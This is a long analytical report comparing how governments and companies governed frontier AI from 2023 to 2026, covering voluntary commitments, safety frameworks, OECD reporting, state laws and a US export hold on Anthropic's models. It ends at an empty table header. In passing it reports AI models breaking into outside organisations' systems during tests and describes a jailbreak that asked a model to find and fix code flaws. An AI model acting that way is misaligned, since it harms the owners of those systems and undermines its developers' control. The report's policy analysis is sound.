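| Strong | Lack of transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing different groups together |
| Moderate | Fragile systems, bias, unexplainable decisions, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Outside audits, licensing or registration, watermarks, model evaluations, adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, controls on data and computing, liability, pilot schemes |

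The United States and China agreed more about what could go wrong than about what to do. For example, Siddiqui and colleagues found concern about chemical and biological weapons on both sides, though more of it in the American documents. Biden's order addressed how much a model adds to what someone could already do with the internet. A safety benchmark from a Chinese state-linked institute listed hazardous chemicals under illegal content, next to gambling and pornography. A test written for that list would check whether a chatbot produces forbidden text, but would not necessarily show whether a novice could follow the instructions.

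The American and Chinese approaches differed in a similar way on outside audits. American companies had promised independent testing because outsiders might find what their own staff missed. A Chinese company's white paper presented a neutral third party as an option for providers that could not do the assessment themselves. Both countries also had a form of registration, which depended on compute in the United States and on a service's influence over public opinion in China.

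The researchers were looking for subjects the two governments could usefully discuss, and their method suits that aim better than it measures convergence. They describe strong and moderate overlaps in detail but give weak ones little more than a line in a table. Their "strong" rating is also sometimes generous. For example, much of the Chinese evidence on bringing different groups together came from draft laws that scholars had written and no legislature had adopted. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, so its revocation removed a large part of the agreement.

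In *Digital Empires* (2023), the legal scholar Anu Bradford focuses on what governments want rather than on particular clauses, and distinguishes three models for governing digital technology. The American model is market-driven. It relies on companies and competition, protects free speech and keeps the state's role small. The Chinese model is state-driven, and the government uses technology for economic growth, social control and political stability. The European model is rights-driven, and the state is responsible for protecting individuals, democracy and a fair distribution of the gains.

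Bradford's scheme explains the purposes of the 2023 texts well. It accounts for the core socialist values in China's rules, the White House's decision to begin with companies' promises, and the EU's long list of high-risk uses such as hiring. It explains the newest provisions less well, because frontier AI seems to have moved all three governments somewhat away from their usual approaches. Biden used a Korean War statute to demand information from private companies, which does not fit a market-driven approach. The Chinese ministries dropped a fine and relaxed their standard of truth to help industry. The EU's heaviest duties for general-purpose models begin at a set amount of training computation, with no reference to rights.

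The British and G7 approaches do not fully match any of the three models. Britain's white paper was close to the American model, but the government also set up a state laboratory to test companies' products. The United States and the EU could both accept the Hiroshima code largely because each could implement it in its own way.

### What comparing texts cannot show

This evidence comes mainly from documents, which can give a poor idea of how officials apply them. In practice, China's "filing" worked much like a licence, and a year after Biden's order, the continuing reports under it had amounted to one survey. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss such details of implementation, as well as unpublished reasons for a policy.

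Comparisons of AI rules can also miss other laws that apply to AI. British equality law applies to a hiring tool whether or not the white paper mentions it, and China's largest fines come from its data protection statute. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* partly corrects for this by rating the maturity of each country's digital law. It puts the EU and China at one end and the United States at the other, almost the reverse of what a simple contrast between democracies and China would suggest.

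The G7 clearly borrowed from the White House, since whole phrases match and the White House text came first. In most other cases, similar wording does not show who influenced whom, because two governments may have consulted the same scientists or reacted separately to the same chatbot. The reasons for choosing a particular number are also unclear from the text alone. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* warns that industry lobbying can produce compute thresholds just above the models already on sale. Biden's threshold was above virtually every existing model, which is consistent with such lobbying but equally consistent with an honest attempt to prepare for larger models.

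Documents may also understate convergence, because Chinese developers read their American competitors' publications. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a white paper by the Chinese company Tencent discussed the model evaluations under way in the United States, although no Chinese rule required Tencent to copy them.

### The case for convergence and the case against

By the end of 2023, governments with very different politics had named some of the same extreme dangers. The American, British and G7 columns of the table include versions of the same concerns about weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, and China and the EU endorsed the British version at Bletchley. The 2019 OECD principles had covered safety in much more general terms.

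The remedies also overlapped in testing, protecting models against theft and labelling synthetic media, though not every government asked for all three. A developer that red-teamed a model for biological and cyber risks could reuse much of that work in its report to the US government, its assessment for the EU and its public statement under the G7 code. This was a practical benefit to the dozen or so companies able to build such models, even without a treaty.

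The opposing case is that these similarities disappear when regulators apply the rules to particular systems. In China, a "safe" chatbot is, among other things, one that does not undermine the socialist system. The US order covered the largest models mainly for national security reasons, while the EU sought to protect health and fundamental rights as well as safety. A test designed for one of these purposes may be useless for another. A chatbot that scores well on Chinese political questions could still help someone write malware, and one that is harmless by American standards could be impossible to launch in China.

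The approaches differ further in their triggers and penalties, as the worked example shows. A company that neglected safety might lose up to 3% of its turnover in one market but suffer only some reputational damage in another. The Bletchley Declaration and the Hiroshima code both expressly allowed for such differences.

Which case is stronger depends on whether common standards must lead to the same decision about the same model. The year 2023 produced no rules that would do so, but it did produce the beginnings of a shared list of things to worry about and check.

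### The four questions answered for 2023

By the end of 2023, governments largely used the same words for AI guardrails, and more so than in January. They already shared terms such as safety, transparency and accountability, and during the year they added terms for frontier models, including red-teaming, misuse and loss of control. Some shared terms, especially "safety", still meant different things to different governments.

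The five approaches shared some practices. The White House commitments, the Hiroshima code and the EU's agreed rules overlapped considerably on testing, security and documentation. China also had systems assessed before public release, but mostly for different faults, and Britain left testing voluntary.

The five approaches did not set the same thresholds or tests. There were no compute thresholds in January and two by December, but one was ten times the other and they counted different things. No other government adopted China's draft pass rates, and the group that discussed testing at Bletchley had not yet agreed on a common method.

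The governments differed most in the consequences for noncompliance. These ranged from suspension in China and large future fines in the EU to no legal penalty for ignoring the Hiroshima code or Britain's requests for access.

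## Whether companies kept voluntary commitments, 2024 to 2026

The White House commitments of 2023 had a list of signatories but nobody to check on them, and the Hiroshima code had neither. Checking became easier over the next three years as academics scored companies on the White House text, developers published their own safety limits after a summit in Seoul, and the OECD opened a public questionnaire on the Hiroshima code.

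### Scores on the White House commitments

Apple joined the 15 original signatories in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators drawn from the text, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator describes. Two researchers scored each company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%). The whole team discussed the rest. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

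The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had only five months to comply, came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. For example, a firm that trains few models of its own has little to report about protecting model weights.

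Companies did worst on the security of model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. But a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Companies have a good reason not to publish how they guard their weights, and only one of the eight commitments required public reports. Secrecy probably doesn't explain all the zeros, though, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to earn two of the three points.

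Some high scores are equally misleading. The average for watermarking and provenance was 92%, but half the companies got full marks because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. Every company earned the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which also helps to promote them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI safety institute. They were also the only two whose red-teaming covered every danger on the White House list.

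The scores also don't measure how much the commitments changed what companies did. A company that already planned to red-team its models got the same credit as one that started because it had promised to. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, for example six months after signing, what they have done to meet each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

### What companies promised in Seoul

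On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI summit that followed Bletchley, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* lists Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral AI, IBM, Samsung, xAI, Naver, Cohere and China's Zhipu AI among them. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Two of the later signatories, 01.AI and MiniMax, are also Chinese, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign.

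Each company promised to publish a safety framework describing how it would measure and manage the risks of its frontier models. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* sets out the main duties. The framework would give thresholds at which a risk would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced it, and explain how the company would stay below them. The companies were to publish the thresholds before the next summit, in France in February 2025. If a company could not keep a risk below its threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024).

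This went further than the White House commitments, which did not require a company to hold back a dangerous model. Its weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice later adopted a similar procedure, in which a regulator receives the results.

A threshold is more useful when it is worded precisely. Suppose a developer commits not to release a model that lets novices complete more than a fifth of the steps in making a pathogen, unless its safeguards block 99% of requests for such help in testing. An outsider with the test results could tell whether the developer had kept its word. If the framework only rules out "severe" risks, the developer can decide what "severe" means after seeing the results.

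### How good the frameworks are

By late 2025, 12 companies had published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute, an Emirati research centre. This means none of the three Chinese signatories had kept the most basic promise made in Seoul. IBM and Samsung are in neither group.

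The researchers, from the French non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave equal weight to four parts of the risk management process. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one it met in full. Vague phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm promises.

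| Part of the framework | Median | Highest score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Responsibility and oversight within the company | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The last column gives the score of a hypothetical company that matched the best of the 12 companies on every criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. Cohere had the lowest overall score, 8%.

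The frameworks were weakest on looking for risks that nobody has yet identified, and none scored above 10% on this measure. Most companies watched for a few known dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, which was the central promise made in Seoul. For models that escape human control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they had. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on involving internal auditors.

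Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors. A company that does this can release a dangerous model because a rival has already released a similar one, so standards can fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

xAI's framework shows how a threshold can disappear. Its draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released its model Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded those in the draft. The final framework came out in August without them.

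The criteria, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational, require much more than the Seoul text did, so the median of 18% is not the share of their Seoul promises that companies kept. The researchers also judged only what companies had written, so a firm with good practices and a thin document would score badly. SaferAI helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third, though the researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind here, but the website AI Lab Watch, which looks at a company's wider conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

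The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on a broader set of measures, failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Mistral, which has its headquarters in the EU, came last. Both Mistral and xAI had signed the Seoul commitments.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In March 2024, the G7's digital ministers committed to developing a way to monitor how companies applied the Hiroshima code. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the G7 asked the OECD to design it. The OECD tested a draft questionnaire with 20 organisations in the summer of 2024 and launched the final version on 7 February 2025.

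The Hiroshima reporting framework had 39 questions, most of them open-ended, under seven themes:

- identifying and evaluating risks;
- managing risks and securing information;
- transparency about advanced AI systems;
- governance within the organisation and handling of incidents;
- showing where content came from;
- research and investment in safety;
- advancing human and global interests.

Together the questions cover the 11 actions in the Hiroshima code. Each organisation describes its practices, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. Participants must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adhered to the OECD's AI principles. China endorsed only the G20's version of those principles, so companies based there are excluded.

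Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff confirm that an organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not check whether the answers are true, and a listing does not certify that the organisation complies with the code. The OECD can remove an organisation from its list for giving false information or acting inconsistently with its report, but because officials do not investigate, someone else would have to notice the problem.

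### Which frontier developers reported

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025 and had 25 by the end of that year. It launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026 and had published another 35 reports by 19 November.

| Developer | First round, 2025 | Version 2.0, to 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
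| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | No |
| Mistral AI | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |

Meta and Mistral helped to design the questionnaire but did not answer it. When version 2.0 came out, the OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete it, including Amazon and Mistral. Fewer than half had completed it by 19 November. The others may still report, since the OECD accepts submissions at any time. However, the OECD expects a new report each year, and Amazon's only report dates from 31 October 2025.

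Most of the other participants were not frontier developers. They included telecommunications companies, consultancies, the Paris transport operator RATP and a South Korean preparatory school.

### What three studies found in the first round

Researchers studied the first round from three angles: what companies wrote, why they wrote it and whether readers could use it.

In *How are AI developers managing risks?*, Perset and Fialho Esposito grouped the answers in the first 20 reports by theme for the OECD and looked for common practices. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the results. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that would trigger extra safeguards. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few had adopted watermarks or similar technical tools, which were mainly in trials at larger firms. Companies selling to consumers tended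 to publish information about their models, while those selling to businesses put it in contracts.

Many of these practices resemble those the EU requires, and EU law may be part of the reason. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noted how often companies cited EU legislation as an influence on their approach. This suggests that practices are converging, though a company can cite a law without changing anything because of it. The OECD took every answer at face value, so its analysis is a useful account of what companies say they do.

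For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed representatives who had written the reports for 11 of the first 19 participants. They held the interviews online in April and May 2025, spent about 30 to 45 minutes on each company, and promised the interviewees anonymity. Most of the interviewees then joined officials and academics at a meeting in Tokyo in June.

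Some companies wrote to impress international bodies or regulators, some to reassure business customers, and others for the public or their own staff. A few mainly rearranged already public information, while others had to collect theirs from departments across the company. Many said this work had improved internal coordination.

Seven of the 11 companies were Japanese and four American. Anthropic was among the eight participants that the researchers could not interview. People who have just written such a report for their employer are also unlikely to criticize it, so the praise for its internal benefits deserves some caution.

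The broadest study, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, Brookings Institution, January 2026), drew on 24 reports, 110 survey responses, and interviews with the framework's designers, AI company staff and civil society representatives. Researchers were the largest group in the survey. About half of all respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail.

Bogen and colleagues found most answers too general to verify. Companies described their red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. The questionnaire was partly responsible, because many questions asked whether an organisation did something, not how it did it, so a company asked whether it protects privacy could answer that it has a privacy policy.

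The largest developers did not necessarily give the most detail. Some answered briefly and linked to pages on their own websites, which they can change or delete after the OECD has published the report. Bogen and colleagues suggest that firms under intense public scrutiny may prefer to control their disclosures in this way, even though they have the staff to answer more fully.

### Whether flexible reporting was worth it

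The first questionnaire let each organisation decide what to cover and how much to write. As a result, 13 of the 24 reports described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused mainly on models. Microsoft's report ran to 60 pages and Anthropic's to ten, according to the appendix by Bogen and colleagues. The South Korean school's report was 14 pages long. A bank comparing Microsoft's safeguards with Anthropic's would have had trouble finding matching answers.

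Supporters of this flexibility argue that it brought in organisations a stricter form would have put off. A consultancy filling in a uniform questionnaire would face questions about training data it had never handled. The broad definition of advanced AI also allowed for newer products such as AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence.

Participants objected most strongly to rankings. When Ema and colleagues showed a sample ranking at the Tokyo meeting, some protested. The researchers came to agree that crude scores could discourage companies from taking part and lead them to write to raise their scores. The concern has some merit, since a company that admitted to a failed safety test could rank below one that kept quiet. But as Bogen and colleagues point out, companies with weak practices have their own reasons to avoid comparison.

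Version 2.0 offers a partial test of the argument that structure drives organisations away. The OECD added tick-boxes to several questions and separated the roles of model developers, application developers and companies that use AI systems. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, published on 23 November 2026, counts 31 reports submitted between June and September, more than in the whole of 2025.

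The comparison is imperfect because the new form was also simpler and France held the G7 presidency in 2026. Nine of the 31 reports came from French organisations, which had submitted none the year before. Nine of the 25 first-round participants had not returned by 19 November. Still, there is no sign that tick-boxes greatly reduced support for the framework.

They also made the answers easier to count. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December, reports that 26 of the 31 organisations built or used AI agents. Twenty of these had specific ways to identify the risks of agents, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent could use, the data it could reach and the other systems it was connected to. That gap can be useful to a regulator, and it would have been hard to find in a collection of essays.

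The case for flexibility is stronger for small organisations than for frontier developers. A loose format attracted schools and consultancies, but Meta and xAI did not take part under either version. The OECD could keep open-ended questions for small participants and ask the few companies that train frontier models for the same short set of figures, such as how often their safeguards fail in testing. Bogen and colleagues recommend a similar approach, with more quantitative measures, different guidance for different kinds of company, and a note of which claims an outside auditor has checked.

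### From published policies to less harm

A published policy reduces harm only if the company follows it and its measures work. None of the studies of 2025 and 2026 measured harm. They provide good evidence that most leading developers have published policies, but much weaker evidence on whether developers follow them and whether the measures work.

Some companies did not follow their own policies. Stelling and colleagues record that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

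The record of OpenAI and Anthropic is harder to interpret. They had the two highest scores for both the White House commitments and the Seoul frameworks, and each answered the OECD's questionnaire twice. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute also ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. Yet both companies' models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests.

These incidents show that high marks for written policies did not guarantee that a company could contain its agents. The studies had already found weaknesses in the Seoul frameworks' plans for loss of control and in the OECD participants' assessments of agents. The incidents don't prove that the commitments were useless, however. Both companies disclose more than most, so outsiders hear about more of their failures, and the incidents might have been worse without any safeguards.

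Better evidence would require repeating the same tests at several companies as their policies change, or incident records that do not depend on companies choosing to report. Without either, the benefits companies describe, such as clearer responsibilities and better communication between departments, are plausible but self-reported.

Some of these voluntary documents now have legal consequences. A 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to follow their frameworks, but also a reason to put less in them, because a vague promise is harder to break.

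## Changes to American, British and Chinese rules, 2024 to 2026

California's fines are among the few legal penalties for frontier developers introduced in the United States after 2023. The federal government dropped its reporting requirements in January 2025 and spent much of that year trying to stop states from setting their own. In June 2026, it issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. Britain promised a law on frontier models but delayed it. China kept adding binding rules, mostly about what people see online, and published advice on more extreme risks.

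### What survived Biden's order

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on the day he took office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he did this through Order 14148, which rescinded a batch of Biden's orders. Three days later, in Order 14179, he told officials to review what agencies had done under Order 14110 and undo whatever conflicted with his own policy.

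The Commerce Department had not finished its rule on quarterly reports, so the duty to report training runs above 10^26 operations ended with the order. The Defense Production Act did not change, and a later president could use it to ask the same questions. NIST's guidance on generative AI also remained in place, since it had always been voluntary.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to evaluate foreign AI systems as well as American ones, and to resist foreign regulation that burdened American companies. Its new remit left out bias and other harms to society, which the original one had included.

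The institute's access to models still grew. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to give it access to their major new models before and after release. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026. The voluntary part of Biden's policy therefore expanded under Trump, even though he had abolished the compulsory part. The Congressional Research Service points out that the 2024 agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

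### California's law and the fight over the states

California's legislature had first passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to assess the risks of their models and put reasonable safeguards in place before release, with outside auditors checking them. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state Board of Frontier Models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, although he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

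Its successor, SB 53, relies on disclosure. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it;
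- regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models inside the company.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

The clause on internal use matters because few other rules apply before a model reaches customers. China's Interim Measures do not, and lawyers dispute whether the EU's duties do. But SB 53 does not require models to pass any test. A company may release a dangerous model if its own framework allows it, and the state can punish the company only for breaking a promise, failing to file a report or making a misleading statement.

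New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. By June 2026 there were three state laws for frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of an emerging consensus, in the states and abroad, on making developers write and publish safety frameworks. That description is fair, but companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks before any law required them, so the states mostly made an existing practice mandatory.

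In June 2025 senators rewrote a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI rules so that states would have to comply to receive certain broadband money, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. A few weeks later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Trump again tied broadband money to state AI rules in Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

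The order gave four agencies work to do:

| Agency | Task |
|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court |
| Commerce Department | List "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and deny those states some of the remaining broadband money |
| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws |
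| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful answers |

None of this cancelled a state law. Only Congress or a court can do that, and a president's order gives neither a new reason to. The only state law Trump named was Colorado's, on algorithmic discrimination. But the order also required the Commerce Department to look for laws that might compel companies to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment, which protects free speech. SB 53 is an obvious candidate because it consists mainly of disclosure requirements. However, most large developers already publish what it requires, so it is hard to present the law as a serious burden on them.

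Despite the campaign, California state politicians put forward proposals in November 2026 for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model far better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting software flaws, and federal policy changed as a result. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" afterwards among officials who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI.

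The White House prepared an executive order in May 2026, dropped it when companies complained of overregulation, and replaced it two weeks later with a softer one. Under the first version, the government would have asked for access to new models 90 days before public release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump signed the second on 2 June as Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

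The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations and a voluntary scheme for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would designate a model that scored above a set threshold on the test as a "covered frontier model". Under the scheme, a company can ask whether a model it is developing meets that definition. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners, such as banks or utilities that need to repair their own software first.

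| | Order 14110, October 2023 | Order 14409, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a model in | Training above 10^26 operations, a published interim threshold | A classified test of cyber capability |
| Who decides | Anyone who can count operations | The director of the NSA |
| What the developer does | Must report | May give access |
| What officials receive | Training plans, security measures, the company's own test results | The model itself |
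| When | From the planning of a training run | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Dangers | Weapons, cyberattack, loss of human control | Cyberattack |
| Large computing clusters | Owners must report them | Not covered |
| Lead agencies | Commerce Department, with test guidance from NIST | Treasury, NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA; NIST only consulted |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

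The 2026 order's trigger is better than Biden's in that it tests hacking ability directly, whatever the size of the training run. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, so Biden's threshold would have missed them however well they could hack. But because the newer trigger tests only hacking, the 2026 order would not cover a model that is mediocre at hacking and excellent at designing pathogens. The 2023 order would have required the developer to report such a model if its training run was large enough.

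The two orders also differ in what a developer can know in advance. Under Biden's order, a company could work out from its own plans, months ahead, that it would have to report. Under the other order, a company cannot run the classified test itself, and nobody outside the government can check whether officials apply the threshold evenly to competing developers. There are sound reasons to keep the test secret, since publishing it would show attackers which skills worry the NSA and let developers train for it. But secrecy means that Congress, foreign governments and customers have to take the result on trust.

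Access to a model is more useful than a report about it because officials can run their own tests. However, Tanner and colleagues note that the order gives the 30-day window no purpose beyond determining whether a model is covered, and that it is unclear how the scheme relates to CAISI's existing agreements. "Up to 30 days" also sets no minimum, so a developer could give officials its model on a Monday, release it to its partners that Wednesday, and still fit the wording.

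The Congressional Research Service also notes that major developers might decline to take part, that the criteria might be too narrow, and that the review might be too short to find the risks. It adds that a government store of sensitive details about models and software flaws would attract attackers. It sees the order as continuing a move from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security.

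### The hold on Anthropic's models

Under the June order, nothing in the section on frontier models may be read as authorising a compulsory licence, and another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged. This is weaker than Defense One's report that the order "forbids" agencies to impose licensing. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those existing powers to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic.

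Officials had first asked Anthropic, without success, to pause the release of its newest models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the company received a letter from Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before any foreign national anywhere, including its own staff, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

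The government and the company described the problem differently. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, which essentially involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the technique had turned up only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. It argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. The official who spoke to Axios gave a broader reason, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, which might take a few weeks.

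These justifications are quite different. If the jailbreak was the problem, Anthropic could fix it, and its point about rival models is strong. If the government needed time to repair its own systems, the quality of Fable's safeguards mattered less, but a short delay before release would have been a better way to provide that time than a recall. The rejected 90-day draft might have provided such a delay.

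The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department had often sent such letters to sellers of chips and chip-making equipment, naming particular buyers in China. The department had never used one on this scale. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

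The second ground fits a worldwide ban poorly, because it concerns specific countries and the letter applied equally to an ordinary user in Norway. The dispute over the first ground is about what counts as an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. On the Commerce Department's theory, Anthropic exports Fable to India when an Indian engineer living in Seattle uses it to check some code.

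Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this a considerable stretch. The engineer sees only the model's reply, never its weights or source code. The department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. Three of its advisory opinions, which Mayer Brown cites, also treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests at least some lawmakers think it lacks that power now.

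The department would most likely answer that access transfers some of the technology to a foreign laboratory, because it allows distillation. Harvard Law Review counters that engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, slowly and imperfectly, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a release of its source code. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein took a more favourable view in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), judging the authority plausible but the facts murky. He has also suggested that individual answers might themselves be controlled technology. That argument works best for an answer containing a working cyberweapon. It hardly justifies controlling every answer a model gives, and the letter controlled the models without mentioning particular answers.

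The hold was short. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to annul the letter. On 26 June the department let certain trusted organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls altogether. Reuters reported in *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, published in The Jerusalem Post, that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks in its models, to work with the government on standards and future releases, and to report malicious activity.

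OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, without waiting for a letter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to thorough testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

After June 2026, it is difficult to call the federal scheme fully voluntary. A developer may decline to share a model, but it has seen what officials did when another developer declined to pause one. The threat of similar action may well be more effective than Biden's reporting duty was, but it is far less predictable, because no published rule specifies what would prompt another letter or how a company could contest it.

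Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told the Financial Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the purpose because it stopped friendly governments from using the models for cyber defence just when they were supposed to (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, The Irish Times, 2026).

### The September accord and the bills before Congress

In late September Trump signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the White House commitments of 2023, did not sign it.

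A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October. It told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December it gave them until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors, and control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

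The 2023 commitments lacked deadlines and outside auditors. The accord still has no basis in statute. The auditors are due before the control standards, so the first of them will start without a common standard to audit against.

Anthropic had said during the hold that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in a statute. By December 2026 Congress had three proposals for such a statute. Each would create a regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals.

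| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
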